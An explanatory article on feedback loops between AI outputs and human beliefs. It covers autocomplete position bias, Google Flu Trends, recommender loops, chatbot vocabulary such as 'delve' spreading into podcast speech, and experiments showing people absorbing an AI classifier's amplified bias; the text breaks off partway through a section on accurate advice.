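# Feedback loops between AI outputs and human beliefs

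## Search autocomplete: an earlier loop between users and machine suggestions

People take up wording, judgements and opinions from AI systems and write text that reflects them, and developers use some of that text to train later systems. This circle of influence is a feedback loop with four links: from AI output to person, from person to text, from text to training data, and from training data to the next model. An error can grow or shrink as it passes round the loop.

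Search engines had a similar loop between people and machine suggestions for years before chatbots appeared. It is easier to study because the company that runs it records nearly every step. When someone types the first letters of a query, the search engine offers a short list of ways to finish it. Researchers call this query autocompletion. Google calls its version Autocomplete and the suggestions "predictions".

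### How a completion gets onto the list

A search engine logs and counts the queries people submit. When a person types "best star trek", it finds the logged queries that begin with those letters and ranks them. The most common ranking is by past frequency, according to Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues in *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion*. The person picks a suggestion or keeps typing. Whatever they submit enters the log and counts as further demand for that query.

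Google lists language, location, trending interest and the user's own past searches among the inputs to Autocomplete. Search Engine Land's *Google expanding types of predictions they remove from autocomplete* repeats the company's 2018 claim that the feature cuts typing by about 25 percent. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, the company also said that Autocomplete helps people complete a search they already intended and does not suggest new kinds of search. If Autocomplete did only that, the search log would accurately record what people want, and the feedback loop would do no harm.

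Engineers train most completion systems to predict what a user will type or pick, as Block, Kidambi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Counterfactual Learning To Rank for Utility-Maximizing Query Autocompletion*. Researchers often grade these systems the same way, treating the query the user finally submitted as the right answer. Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues (2014) used this convention in *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, but acknowledged that the suggestions on screen probably influence what people submit. The feedback loop therefore affects evaluation too, because a system that steers people towards a query gets credit for predicting it.

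### Why the log mixes wanting with seeing

Suppose 100 people type the same few letters, and 50 want completion A while 50 want completion B. Some people pick the first suggestion without reading further, which gives whichever completion is listed first an extra 10 percentage points. The search engine happens to list A first, so the log records 60 picks of A and 40 of B, and a system that ranks by count keeps A on top. If the search engine had listed B first, the same 100 people would have picked B 60 times and A 40 times.

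If a share *s* of people want completion A and first place adds a bonus *b* to its logged share, A stays on top as long as *s* + *b* exceeds one half. With a bonus of 10 percentage points, A stays on top whenever *s* is above 40%. A completion that 41 people in 100 want can therefore stay ahead of one that 59 want, with a log of 51 to 49 in its favour. When *s* is between 40% and 60%, whichever completion starts first stays first.

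Randomizing the order corrects this. If half the people see A first and half see B first, A's average share is (60 + 40)/2 = 50%. In the lopsided case, it is (51 + 31)/2 = 41%. Both averages match A's true share.

The error in this example persists but doesn't grow, since tomorrow's log also splits 60 to 40. A's lead in total picks does grow, reaching 200,000 after a million searches. If tastes then change so that 65% of people want B, B gets 55 of every 100 picks from second place and needs another two million searches to catch up. B catches up sooner if the system gives more weight to recent queries.

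For the error to grow, the suggestions must change what people want. Suppose that after each round the public's lean towards A settles at a fraction *g* of the lean in the last log. This *g* is the loop gain, the factor by which one full trip round the loop multiplies an error. Starting from an even split, with *g* = 0.5, preferences drift to 60–40 and the log to 70–30, and then both stop changing. With *g* = 0.8, preferences end at 90–10 and nobody picks B any more. With *g* = 1, each round adds another ten points until everyone wants A. The values are invented, and none of the experiments described below follows people for enough rounds to estimate *g*.

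### Measuring position bias, and correcting for it

Position bias is the extra use a suggestion gets because it is listed first. Mitra and colleagues looked for it in about 1.6 million queries logged by Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in the first week of February 2014. Users chose the second suggestion less than 40% as often as the first. The researchers noted that lower suggestions might be less relevant, or people might simply trust the top of the list, and that they could not separate these explanations using the log.

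Hofmann and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of a completion's position from the effect of its quality. They tracked participants' eyes during 14 search tasks. Some tasks showed completions in the search engine's usual order and others in random order, without the participants being told. Participants concentrated on the top of the list either way. This was a laboratory study, and technical faults and skipped tasks upset the planned balance of the design, but randomizing the order is the right way to test the question. The experiment also showed a drawback of shuffling, since ranking quality affected how people used the suggestions and how many result pages they visited.

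The alternative is to leave the order unchanged and correct the log afterwards. The usual model assumes that a person clicks an item exactly when they have looked at it and it is relevant to them. If people look at place *k* with probability *p<sub>k</sub>*, and a share *r* of them find the item relevant, the expected click rate is *p<sub>k</sub>* × *r*. Dividing each click by *p<sub>k</sub>*, which is called inverse propensity weighting, therefore gives *r* on average. In the example above, a completion in second place gets two thirds as many picks as an equally popular one in first, so each second-place pick should count 1.5 times. The 40 picks then count as 60, which restores the tie.

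The correction depends on knowing *p<sub>k</sub>*. Block and colleagues, who apply the method to the search results behind each completion, assume in their experiments that attention falls as 1/*k*, so a click in tenth place counts ten times as much as a click in first. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) derives its weights from observed click ratios and a tuning parameter, giving 1.19 for second place and only 2.51 for tenth. Estimates of demand for the same low-ranked item could therefore differ fourfold. According to the 2023 paper, real click logs also contain invalid and malicious clicks, which correcting for position does not remove.

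The correction can also make the estimate less stable. Block and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the variance of the corrected estimate has no upper limit, because one click on an item people hardly ever see can outweigh all the others. Engineers cap the weights to prevent this, which lets some bias back in. If an item never appears, *p* is zero and it collects no clicks, so weighting can't correct for its absence.

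Even a perfect correction would only recover what people would have picked from a fair list. Block and colleagues point out that users often don't know which query will serve them best, so a system that imitates them can become no better than they are. They propose judging each completion by what people went on to click or buy. Those clicks and purchases still come from inside the system, but they are a more direct measure of whether the search worked.

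### Google Flu Trends

The same contamination matters more when someone uses the search log to measure the outside world. Google built Flu Trends to estimate from search volumes what share of doctor visits the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would later report as being for flu-like illness. In early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's, and it was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013.

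Part of the problem was overfitting. The engineers had searched 50 million terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points, and some of those terms tracked winter more than flu. But Google had also changed its search pages. In June 2011 it announced that it was suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who looked up the flu might now be prompted to search for flu treatments, and Flu Trends used the relative volume of such searches to estimate illness.

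The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Searches for treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the forecast's errors. But Google never published the 45 terms in its model, so outsiders had to infer what had gone wrong from terms that correlated with its output. The main rival explanation, a press panic in the winter of 2012–13, cannot account for errors that lasted more than two years.

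Flu Trends is relevant to two links in the loop, from output to person and from person to text. Its forecast did not feed back into the suggestions, so the loop was not closed. It also shows how independent evidence (information that has not passed through the loop) can reduce error. The mean absolute error of Flu Trends was 0.486, compared with 0.311 for a simple projection from CDC reports that were already weeks old. A model that combined the two had an error of 0.232, so the search data did hold useful information when corrected with counts from doctors' offices.

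### From suggestions to opinions

It is harder to settle whether suggestions change opinions as well as queries. Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) make the boldest claim in *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, a white paper from Epstein's own institute. They told 661 people from 49 US states about two candidates for prime minister of Australia, then showed most of them a mock search engine with one candidate's name in the search box and four suggestions below it. Clicking a positive suggestion led to search results that favoured that candidate, while clicking a negative one led to results that favoured the opponent. A control group saw no suggestions and went straight to search results.

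| What participants saw | Shift towards the favoured candidate |
|---|---|
| No suggestions, straight to results | 37.1% |
| Four positive suggestions | 35.6% |
| Three positive, one negative | 1.8% |
| Four negative | −43.4% |

The single negative suggestion drew more than 40% of the clicks, which is why it wiped out nearly all of the shift. But the control group shifted as much as the group with four positive suggestions, so the deliberately one-sided results pages seem to have persuaded people, and the suggestions determined which page they reached. The paper's headline win margin of nearly 80% adds together the two extreme conditions and doesn't describe a real election. The dblp listing for *Computers in Human Behavior, Volume 160* (2024) shows that Epstein later published a journal article on the effect with other co-authors.

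Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) tested how the order of search results affects voting preferences in three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Biased rankings shifted preferences by 39.0%. Warnings about the bias weakened the effect, but only alternating the order of the results, the same remedy as in the worked example, removed it.

People's search terms can reflect what they already believe. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants in total. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, then wrote a search term to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction, and this lean correlated weakly with prior belief (*r* between 0.13 and 0.24). When people chose a food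 or drink they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34, and only 8% said they had been looking for confirmation.

Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people narrow search queries. Across six topics and 1,658 people, those assigned to search for "nuclear energy is good", for example, ended up with different opinions from those assigned "nuclear energy is bad". The differences ranged from 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. A further group saw identical results under different search terms and showed no difference in opinion, so the search results caused the differences, not the wording of the query alone. In a laboratory study with 346 students, 52% of those who searched for the benefits of caffeine took home a caffeinated energy drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

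Asking people to run a second search did not help, and asking them beforehand to imagine the opposite search helped only partly. Broader results worked better, and participants rated them just as useful and relevant. These studies measured beliefs minutes after a search, so they show influence but not lasting change. They did not test autocompletion, but they give a reason to expect that popular queries reflect popular preconceptions. Autocomplete that ranks queries by frequency would then suggest those queries to the next person who starts typing.

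Searching online to evaluate false news articles can also make people more likely to believe them, as Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) found in five experiments reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*.

### Audits of harmful completions, and what Google changed

People outside the search companies have audited completions for over a decade. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024) traces the practice back to 2013, when UN Women drew attention to completions about women, and Baker and Potts drew attention to completions about LGBTQI people. For *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021), researchers collected completions by typing questions of the form "Why are [group] so" into Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. They reasoned that completions come from popular queries and so reveal beliefs that people would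 not admit to in a survey.

Autocomplete suggestions are only partly reliable as evidence of what people search for, because appearing on the list makes a suggestion more popular and companies filter the list. In 2021, Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo returned no stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. Given what Baker and Potts had found eight years earlier, moderation is a more likely cause than people no longer typing such things. *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (2024) cites earlier work by Leidinger and Rogers that found different moderation strategies at the three companies.

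Courts in several countries have ruled against Google over its autocompletions. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (2020) recounts a suit over "cnfdi arnaque", a completion that paired an organisation's name with the French word for a scam. Google argued that its algorithm merely reflected what users had searched for, but the court held the company responsible. Google lost a similar case in Italy, and a court in Japan ordered it to disable completions that linked a man to crimes he had not been involved in. The 2020 paper notes that harmful completions arise when ordinary users try to expose or confirm a rumour. Their searches add to the query's count whether or not they believe the rumour. The paper also notes that organisations use bots to plant harmful completions.

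Google introduced a policy on named people in 2016 and widened its removals in 2018. Its current rules bar predictions that take a position for or against a politician or party, make hazardous health claims, or attach disparaging terms to named individuals. Google said in 2020 that it has the policy on names because people might otherwise form an impression of someone "solely off predictions". That reason is hard to reconcile with the idea that Autocomplete only finishes thoughts people already had. The removals stop the barred predictions from reaching users but don't change the record of what people search for. Anyone can still type the full query, and Google does not apply the removals to Google Trends, its public tool for measuring search interest.

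### Recommender systems, where the wants move too

A recommender system (the software that picks the next video, product or news story) creates the same loop, with greater consequences for people's tastes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model what happens when being shown an item changes a person's interest in it. They represent interest as a number μ, which is positive for liking and negative for dislike. Clicking on the item raises μ, and seeing it without clicking lowers μ. They call interest degenerate if μ ends up arbitrarily far from where it started.

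In their simplest version, each showing changes interest from μ to (1 + *k*)μ + *b*, where the factor 1 + *k* is a loop gain. If 1 + *k* exceeds 1, interest grows exponentially. With *k* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, it reaches 2.6 times its starting value after ten showings and nearly 14,000 times after a hundred. The general theorems allow for chance. If there is always some probability of a step up above some threshold, and of a step down below it, interest will eventually exceed any bound with probability 1. If steps are also limited in size, and the average step at the extremes points outward by more than a fixed amount, interest goes to positive or negative infinity.

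They then simulated a user who saw five items at a time for 5,000 rounds, under five ways of choosing the items. The slide was fastest with a system that knew which items would reinforce themselves most, followed by one that knew the user's interests exactly. Two standard learning algorithms were slower, and random choice was slowest, so better prediction made the problem worse. Random choice had solved the problem with A and B, where the user's wants were fixed and only the log was wrong, but it did not solve it here, because the wants themselves were changing. Adding a little randomness to a learning system could even speed up the slide, by helping it find the items that hook people fastest. The remedy that worked in theory was a steady supply of new items, large enough that no item had to keep reappearing indefinitely.

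This work uses mathematics and simulation, with a single imaginary user and no real data. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) criticizes the model for treating users and items as independent of one another, even though many recommenders infer one person's taste from other people's.

Evidence from real platforms is mixed in the studies up to 2018 that Jiang and colleagues review. On MovieLens, a film-rating site, Nguyen and colleagues found that both the range of films recommended to people and the range they watched narrowed over time. Barberá and colleagues found signs of political echo chambers on Twitter, while several studies of online news found evidence against them. Flaxman, Goel and Rao found that using online services was associated with both more polarisation and more exposure to the other side. On Facebook, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic concluded that users' own choices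 mattered more than the algorithm. Jiang and colleagues read the Facebook result as support for their view that a recommender speeds up or slows down a process whose direction depends on the user. It could equally mean that the gain on most topics is below 1. Choosing between these readings requires a measure of how people's interests changed, as well as data on what they clicked.

### What carries over to chatbots

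Chatbot ratings, like autocomplete data, reflect what people have been shown as well as what they want. Preference training adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, but people can only rate answers they have received. As with search, the wording of a question also affects what users come to believe. When Leung and Urminsky replaced Google results with ChatGPT answers, slanted questions still moved opinions apart by about half a standard deviation on three of four topics, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. A chatbot instructed to give a balanced answer shifted beliefs more than one told to give the most relevant answer, and users found it no less useful.

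Autocomplete differs from chatbots in other ways. A completion is a few words long, and the search company can quickly rerank or delete it. A chatbot's answer comes with reasons, which a person can adopt and repeat in their own words weeks later. Writing assistants that suggest the next phrase fall somewhere in between. A chatbot also usually gives only one answer, so the user has no list of alternatives to compare it with.

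Autocomplete and chatbots differ most in how their influence on users returns to the system. A search engine records what it showed, to whom and in which position, and all the corrections described above depend on that record. Much of a chatbot's influence returns through essays, posts and articles that people publish under their own names and that developers collect much later as training text. These texts don't record whether the writer consulted a model or what the model answered, so an engineer who wanted to reweight them would have no *p<sub>k</sub>* to divide by.

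## How AI vocabulary enters human speech

Readers of a published text usually can't tell whether its author chose a word or accepted it from a chatbot. The best-known example of a word chatbots favour is "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that forms of the word rose from about 1 per million words of biomedical abstracts in 2020 to about 28 per million in early 2024, a little over a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that in news writing, words chatbots favour also became more common after the release in most of the languages, while matched comparison words did not. Some writers may have learned these words and used them themselves, while others may have pasted them from a chatbot.

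Unscripted speech is a better test of uptake (a lasting change in a person's own words, judgements or opinions), because speakers can't paste in words and must quickly find them in their own vocabulary. Lectures are less useful because lecturers often read from notes that a model may have drafted. The two main studies therefore use conversational podcasts.

### Finding unscripted talk

The larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), covers podcasts up to April 2026 in its current version. The researchers started with 1.4 million English-language episodes and kept those with at least two speakers and some back-and-forth. Scripted interviews could still pass that test, so three coders listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous they sounded, based on hesitations, repetitions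 and self-corrections. A classifier trained on these ratings, with about 90% accuracy, then screened the rest, leaving 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. The researchers transcribed every episode with the same software because they had noticed an implausible jump in "um" in YouTube's own transcripts around May 2020.

Researchers identified words that ChatGPT uses more than people do by having three OpenAI models polish scientific abstracts written by people. They scored each word by how much polishing increased ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of abstracts containing the word. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, which means that polishing raised the odds of its appearing in an abstract more than fiftyfold.

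### What would have happened without ChatGPT

A rise after November 2022 is weak evidence by itself, since words come and go for many reasons. In the same podcasts "pandemic" was falling and "GPU" was climbing. Yakura and colleagues used the synthetic control method, which builds an estimate of how often people would have said a word if ChatGPT had never appeared. For "delve" it works like this:

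1. Calculate the share of episodes containing "delve" in each month.
2. Set aside the 20 words closest to it in meaning, which might rise or fall along with it, and all words that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses.
3. From the remaining words, pick the 100 whose use followed the most similar course over the six years before the release.
4. Give these words weights that add up to 1, so that their weighted average matches "delve" as closely as possible before the release.
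5. Continue the same weighted average past the release. The gap between it and the actual use of "delve" is the estimated effect.

The resulting blend is about 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with smaller shares of a few other words. These words are similar only in the shape of their curves.

To see how often such a gap would arise by chance, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. The p-value is (*r* + 1)/101, where *r* is the number of comparison words that departed from their own blends at least as much as "delve" did. In science and technology podcasts none did, so the p-value was about 0.01, the lowest this test can produce.

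The method assumes that ChatGPT has not changed how often people use the comparison words. If it has slightly changed everyone's vocabulary, including those words, the gap measures only the difference between its effect on the favoured words and its effect on the comparison words.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its estimated course in two periods, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

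| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sample of all categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The early rise is clear only in science and technology, where removing the ten shows that used "delve" most barely changed it. It is less certain in education and business, and there is no sign of it in sports. People who talk about science may read more AI text, which would explain this pattern, but nobody measured what the speakers had read.

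Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favors most (the top 1%), 28 rose relative to their blends in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. Eight fell, two of them clearly, and one of those two was "underscore", which had one of the highest scores. On average, growth in the use of the 36 words sped up by about 7% a year. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, they found no such acceleration. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech.

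Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then dropped. By the winter of 2025–26, its estimated use was below the expected level in every category, but the interval for the difference excluded zero only in the mixed sample. In science and technology, the data fit a return to the expected level about as well as a fall below it. Use of some other words that AI favours also declined, but use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

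Yakura and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall, which could both be true. One is that the models changed. When polishing abstracts, GPT-3.5 raised the odds of "delve" about 380-fold and GPT-4o about 40-fold, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, lowered them to about 0.7 of the human level. The researchers take this as OpenAI's reaction to the publicity, although counts of a model's words can't show whether anyone removed "delve" on purpose. The other is that people came to recognise the word as a sign of AI and avoided it so they wouldn't sound like a chatbot.

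The change in the models fits the timing of the turn, since GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 for free users in May 2024. It does not explain as well why use of the word fell below its old level, because GPT-4o still used the word heavily and people had not cut back on other words that ChatGPT avoids. GPT-5 has also stopped overusing most of the signature words, so if people's usage depended only on how often the models produced a word, "boast" and "meticulous" should have been falling as well.

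Some separate evidence suggests that people avoid "delve". In 2024 Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts. When one version had "delve" in its first sentence, about 58% preferred the other. Other AI-favoured words made no reliable difference. The apparent drop in sports podcasts, where "delve" had never risen, is harder to interpret. People may be avoiding a word they never took up, or the blend may be unreliable more than three years after the release.

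If "delve" declined mainly because speakers began avoiding it, ridicule of the word corrected the feedback loop. "Meticulous" has not been mocked as much, so speakers have had little reason to drop it.

### Catching a word from a chatbot

Podcasts can't show where any one speaker got a word, so Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 496 people played 12 rounds of a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. In each round, the player worked out which of six pictures the chatbot was looking at, then described that picture aloud. The chatbot had secret instructions to use only one of two everyday synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each player.

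During the game, players used a word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17% if the chatbot had used its synonym. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and the figures were 58% and 23%. When players had to choose between the two labels, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Only 15 of the 496 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

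Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the chatbot caused the change. It is weaker evidence of uptake, because nobody tested the players again the next day. "Mug" and "cup" are also equally familiar, whereas "delve" is rare and rather formal.

According to Yakura and colleagues, people copy each other's words to about the same degree, but millions of people talk to the same chatbot. The researchers simulated 2,000 speakers who copy their neighbours' words at random. A single source that never changes its word and reaches between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers spreads that word much further than an ordinary speaker who also never changes theirs. The word also reaches speakers who have no contact with the source, so a podcast guest could pick up "delve" without ever opening ChatGPT. The simulation shows that this could happen, but the researchers did not fit it to the podcast data.

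### Were these words rising anyway?

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) is more cautious about the cause. It compares 22.1 million words of mostly unscripted talk from 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Twenty AI-associated words rose in frequency by about 23% overall, while 87 of their synonyms barely changed. Of the twenty, 14 rose and six fell. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "realm" and "crucial" fell significantly. "Align" also rose clearly, but that may be because people were talking about AI alignment.

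"Delve" rose by 47%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The reported rates imply roughly 30 uses before 2022 and 50 after, too few to rule out chance. The estimate is close to the 44% that Yakura and colleagues found with far more data, so the two studies conflict less than their significance tests suggest. They differ on "crucial", which rose relative to its blend in the larger study, but the smaller study compares raw frequencies instead of using a blend. The smaller study also takes equal numbers of episodes from each show but not equal numbers of words, and Lex Fridman's podcast makes up about 21% of the earlier material and 31% of the later. His guests' speech habits could account for some of the changes.

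Anderson and colleagues also raise a more basic objection. Nearly all of the 21 words that Juzek and Ward singled out in 2024 were already becoming more common in biomedical abstracts before ChatGPT was released. Perhaps people were picking them up, as they once picked up "touch base" and "awesome", and the models learned the words while their use was growing.

The synthetic control partly accounts for existing trends, because the blend has to match a word's earlier trend as well as its level. It can't rule out that a particular word was about to take off. A whole group of words is less likely to have done so at once, in the months after the release, with the strongest effect among the words most typical of ChatGPT. The experiment rules out a pre-existing trend for "mug" and "cup", but it doesn't explain why podcasters said "delve". The evidence supports the view that models sped up the spread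 of these words, but it doesn't show how common the words would have become otherwise. Speeding up their spread is enough for a feedback loop, because a model that learns a growing habit and repeats it to millions of people amplifies the habit regardless of who started it.

### Where the favourite words come from

In 2024, Juzek and Ward tested whether models favour certain words because they read them often in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict huge amounts of text. The favoured words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's own abstracts, but this check is indirect because companies don't publish their full training data. Juzek and Ward also found no support for a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian English through the workers who rate chatbot answers, though most of their samples of different varieties of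 English were only about a million words long. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* gives another reason to doubt that theory, since chatbots overuse words for related ideas, such as "emphasize" and "innovative", in languages that have little else in common.

Preference training, the later stage that relies on people's ratings, is the better-supported explanation for why models overuse certain words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama model and had each write the rest. The version with preference training used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the version without it, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with fewer than 1. The two versions also differ in other training, so the comparison can't establish that preference training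 caused the difference.

The researchers then tested whether raters prefer such words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in African countries because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose between two abstracts that were similar in length and content, but one used more of these words. The researchers excluded nearly half the participants, mainly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

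Preference training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. In the idealised mathematics of direct preference optimisation, the method Meta used, if raters prefer one answer to another at odds of *o* to 1, training multiplies the model's odds of giving that answer over the other by *o*<sup>1/β</sup>, where β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 are about 1.10 to 1, so with β at 0.1 the multiplier is 1.10<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6. The increase in "underscore" was much larger, but further rounds of training would multiply the odds again.

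It is less clear why raters lean this way. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality. They also point out that raters tend to be young, so models may be spreading a younger generation's taste sooner than it would otherwise spread. If people who pick up words from chatbots later give higher ratings to answers containing them, the feedback loop would be complete without any new text entering pretraining. Nobody has tested whether they rate answers this way. Raters who are wary of "delve" would give answers containing it lower ratings.

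### From words to beliefs

A word is easy to adopt because it commits the speaker to very little. Someone who starts saying "delve" instead of "explore" makes no new claim about the world and doesn't have to give up a belief. An opinion has to fit with what the person already thinks, and other people may argue with it. However, chatbots give reasons for opinions but not for their choice of words, which may make the opinions easier to adopt. The 44% rise in "delve" therefore can't be used to estimate how often people adopt a chatbot's views.

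Anderson and colleagues worry about "seep-in", their term for repeated exposure changing people's social or political attitudes as quietly as it changes their vocabulary. The guessing game makes part of this plausible, since people took on the chatbot's words without any attempt at persuasion and almost without noticing. Yakura and colleagues go further and argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training new models. That follows from their results for style but not for facts, because a geologist who has learned to say "delve" from ChatGPT can still report a measurement that no model has influenced.

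Word counts can also miss a change of belief. A listener may adopt a model's vocabulary while rejecting its answer, or accept the answer and repeat it in their own words. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask people what they think and randomly assign who hears from the model.

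## How AI judgements and opinions become people's own

People can adopt an AI system's judgement to three degrees. Acceptance means adopting the system's answer while it is in front of them. Carry-over means making similar judgements later in the same session or day, without seeing an answer. Persistence means still holding the view weeks afterwards.

Each degree of uptake brings the model's judgement back into the feedback loop differently. Someone who accepts an answer and pastes it into an article passes it on without necessarily believing it. With carry-over, the judgement appears in text the person writes unaided soon afterwards. A persistent view can affect everything the person writes on the subject, and how they rate later chatbot answers. Only persistence is full uptake, and researchers have tested it least.

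### From people to a network and on to other people

The experiment that comes closest to reproducing the full feedback loop uses pictures of faces. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of studies with 1,401 participants in total. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each array were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers knew the right answers because they had morphed the faces from sad to happy in small steps. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants judged 53% of all the arrays to be more sad.

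The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, again half sad and half happy. The network classified 65% as more sad.

Finally, 50 new people did the task. They worked alone for 150 trials and called 49.9% of the arrays more sad. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same array and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, they accepted the network's answer 33% of the time. In a separate test with no second opinion, people changed their answers only 4% of the time.

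The new participants gave their first answer to each array before seeing the network's, so they can't have copied it. The share of these first answers that were "more sad" averaged 56.3% and rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. Participants must therefore have learned the network's tendency and carried it over into their own judgements. But the network's next answer always followed a moment later, and Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the bias lasts.

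### Why the network exaggerated

Training adjusts a classifier to match as many labels as possible. If 53 of 100 people call a hard-to-read array sad, a classifier that must give one answer matches the most labels by answering "sad" every time. When an array is clearly happy, most people say so despite their bias, and the classifier answers "happy" too. The bias therefore changes the classifier's answers only where people are nearly evenly split, and noisy labels create more of these cases.

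A simplified model makes this exact. Let *x* be how sad an array really is, with 0 for a perfectly balanced one, and suppose that the share of people who answer "more sad" is ½ + *b* + *kx*, where *b* is people's bias and *k* is how closely their answers follow the faces. The network classifies an array as "more sad" whenever this share exceeds one half, which happens when *x* is above −*b*/*k*. It therefore misclassifies the slightly happy arrays between −*b*/*k* and 0. Halving *k* makes this band of errors twice as wide, even if *b* stays the same.

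Glickman and Sharot tested the explanation by training the network on four sets of labels. With correct labels, it was 96% accurate and nearly unbiased. When they switched 3% of the correct labels to create a slight lean towards "more sad", the network reproduced the lean of 3 percentage points. When they used participants' real answers, which had the same lean but were right only 63% of the time, the network's lean grew to 15 points. With random labels that had the same lean, the network classified every array as more sad.

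The result applies most directly to systems that always output the most likely answer. A chatbot that picks words at random, in proportion to their learned probabilities, could in principle reproduce a 53–47 split. But preference training can amplify small leanings, as it probably did with words such as "underscore".

### Human chains and misleading labels

Glickman and Sharot also ran the experiment with people in place of the network. A middle group saw other participants' answers to 100 arrays and then judged ten new ones alone. They called 54.8% of the new arrays more sad than happy, which was not significantly different from the original 53%. When a final group of 50 saw the middle group's answers, their own judgements did not become significantly more biased. People in the middle group probably had about the same bias as the answers they saw, so they had little new bias to learn, and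 they had also seen faces outside the experiment. The final group then saw answers that were less biased and less consistent than the network's.

Two further groups saw answers with a false label. The table compares all four groups, with 50 people in each.

| Source of the answers | Label participants saw | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
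| AI | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Whether people switched their answers depended much more on the label than on who had really answered. When they believed they were disagreeing with an AI, they switched about 32% of the time, whether the answers came from the AI or from humans. The bias that carried over into their own judgements depended on both the label and the source, and people learned more bias from the network's answers than from human answers under either label. People who thought they were dealing with an AI probably assumed it was better at the task. It would then be reasonable to learn from it, even though doing so would make them more biased.

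### One trip round the loop

In this experiment, bias passed once from people to a network and then to other people. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the judgements of the people it had influenced, so they did not test whether a second pass would increase the bias further.

The results give only a rough estimate of the loop gain, because it depends on which measure of the first group's bias is used as the starting point. The first group was 3.1 points above an even split and the last group averaged 6.3 points above it, which gives a gain of about 2. But the first group's bias fell from 6.7 points in its first block to 1.9 points afterwards, because people corrected themselves with practice. Depending on which figure is used, the gain is anywhere from 0.9 to 3.4, a range that includes values below 1, where an error dies out, and above 1, where it grows.

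### Accurate advice removes errors

People can learn accuracy from an AI in the same way. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people watched dots move on a screen for one second and estimated the percentage moving right. They worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One always gave the true percentage, one gave answers about 25 points too high, and one gave answers scattered randomly around the truth. The last two had the same average error. Participants always gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

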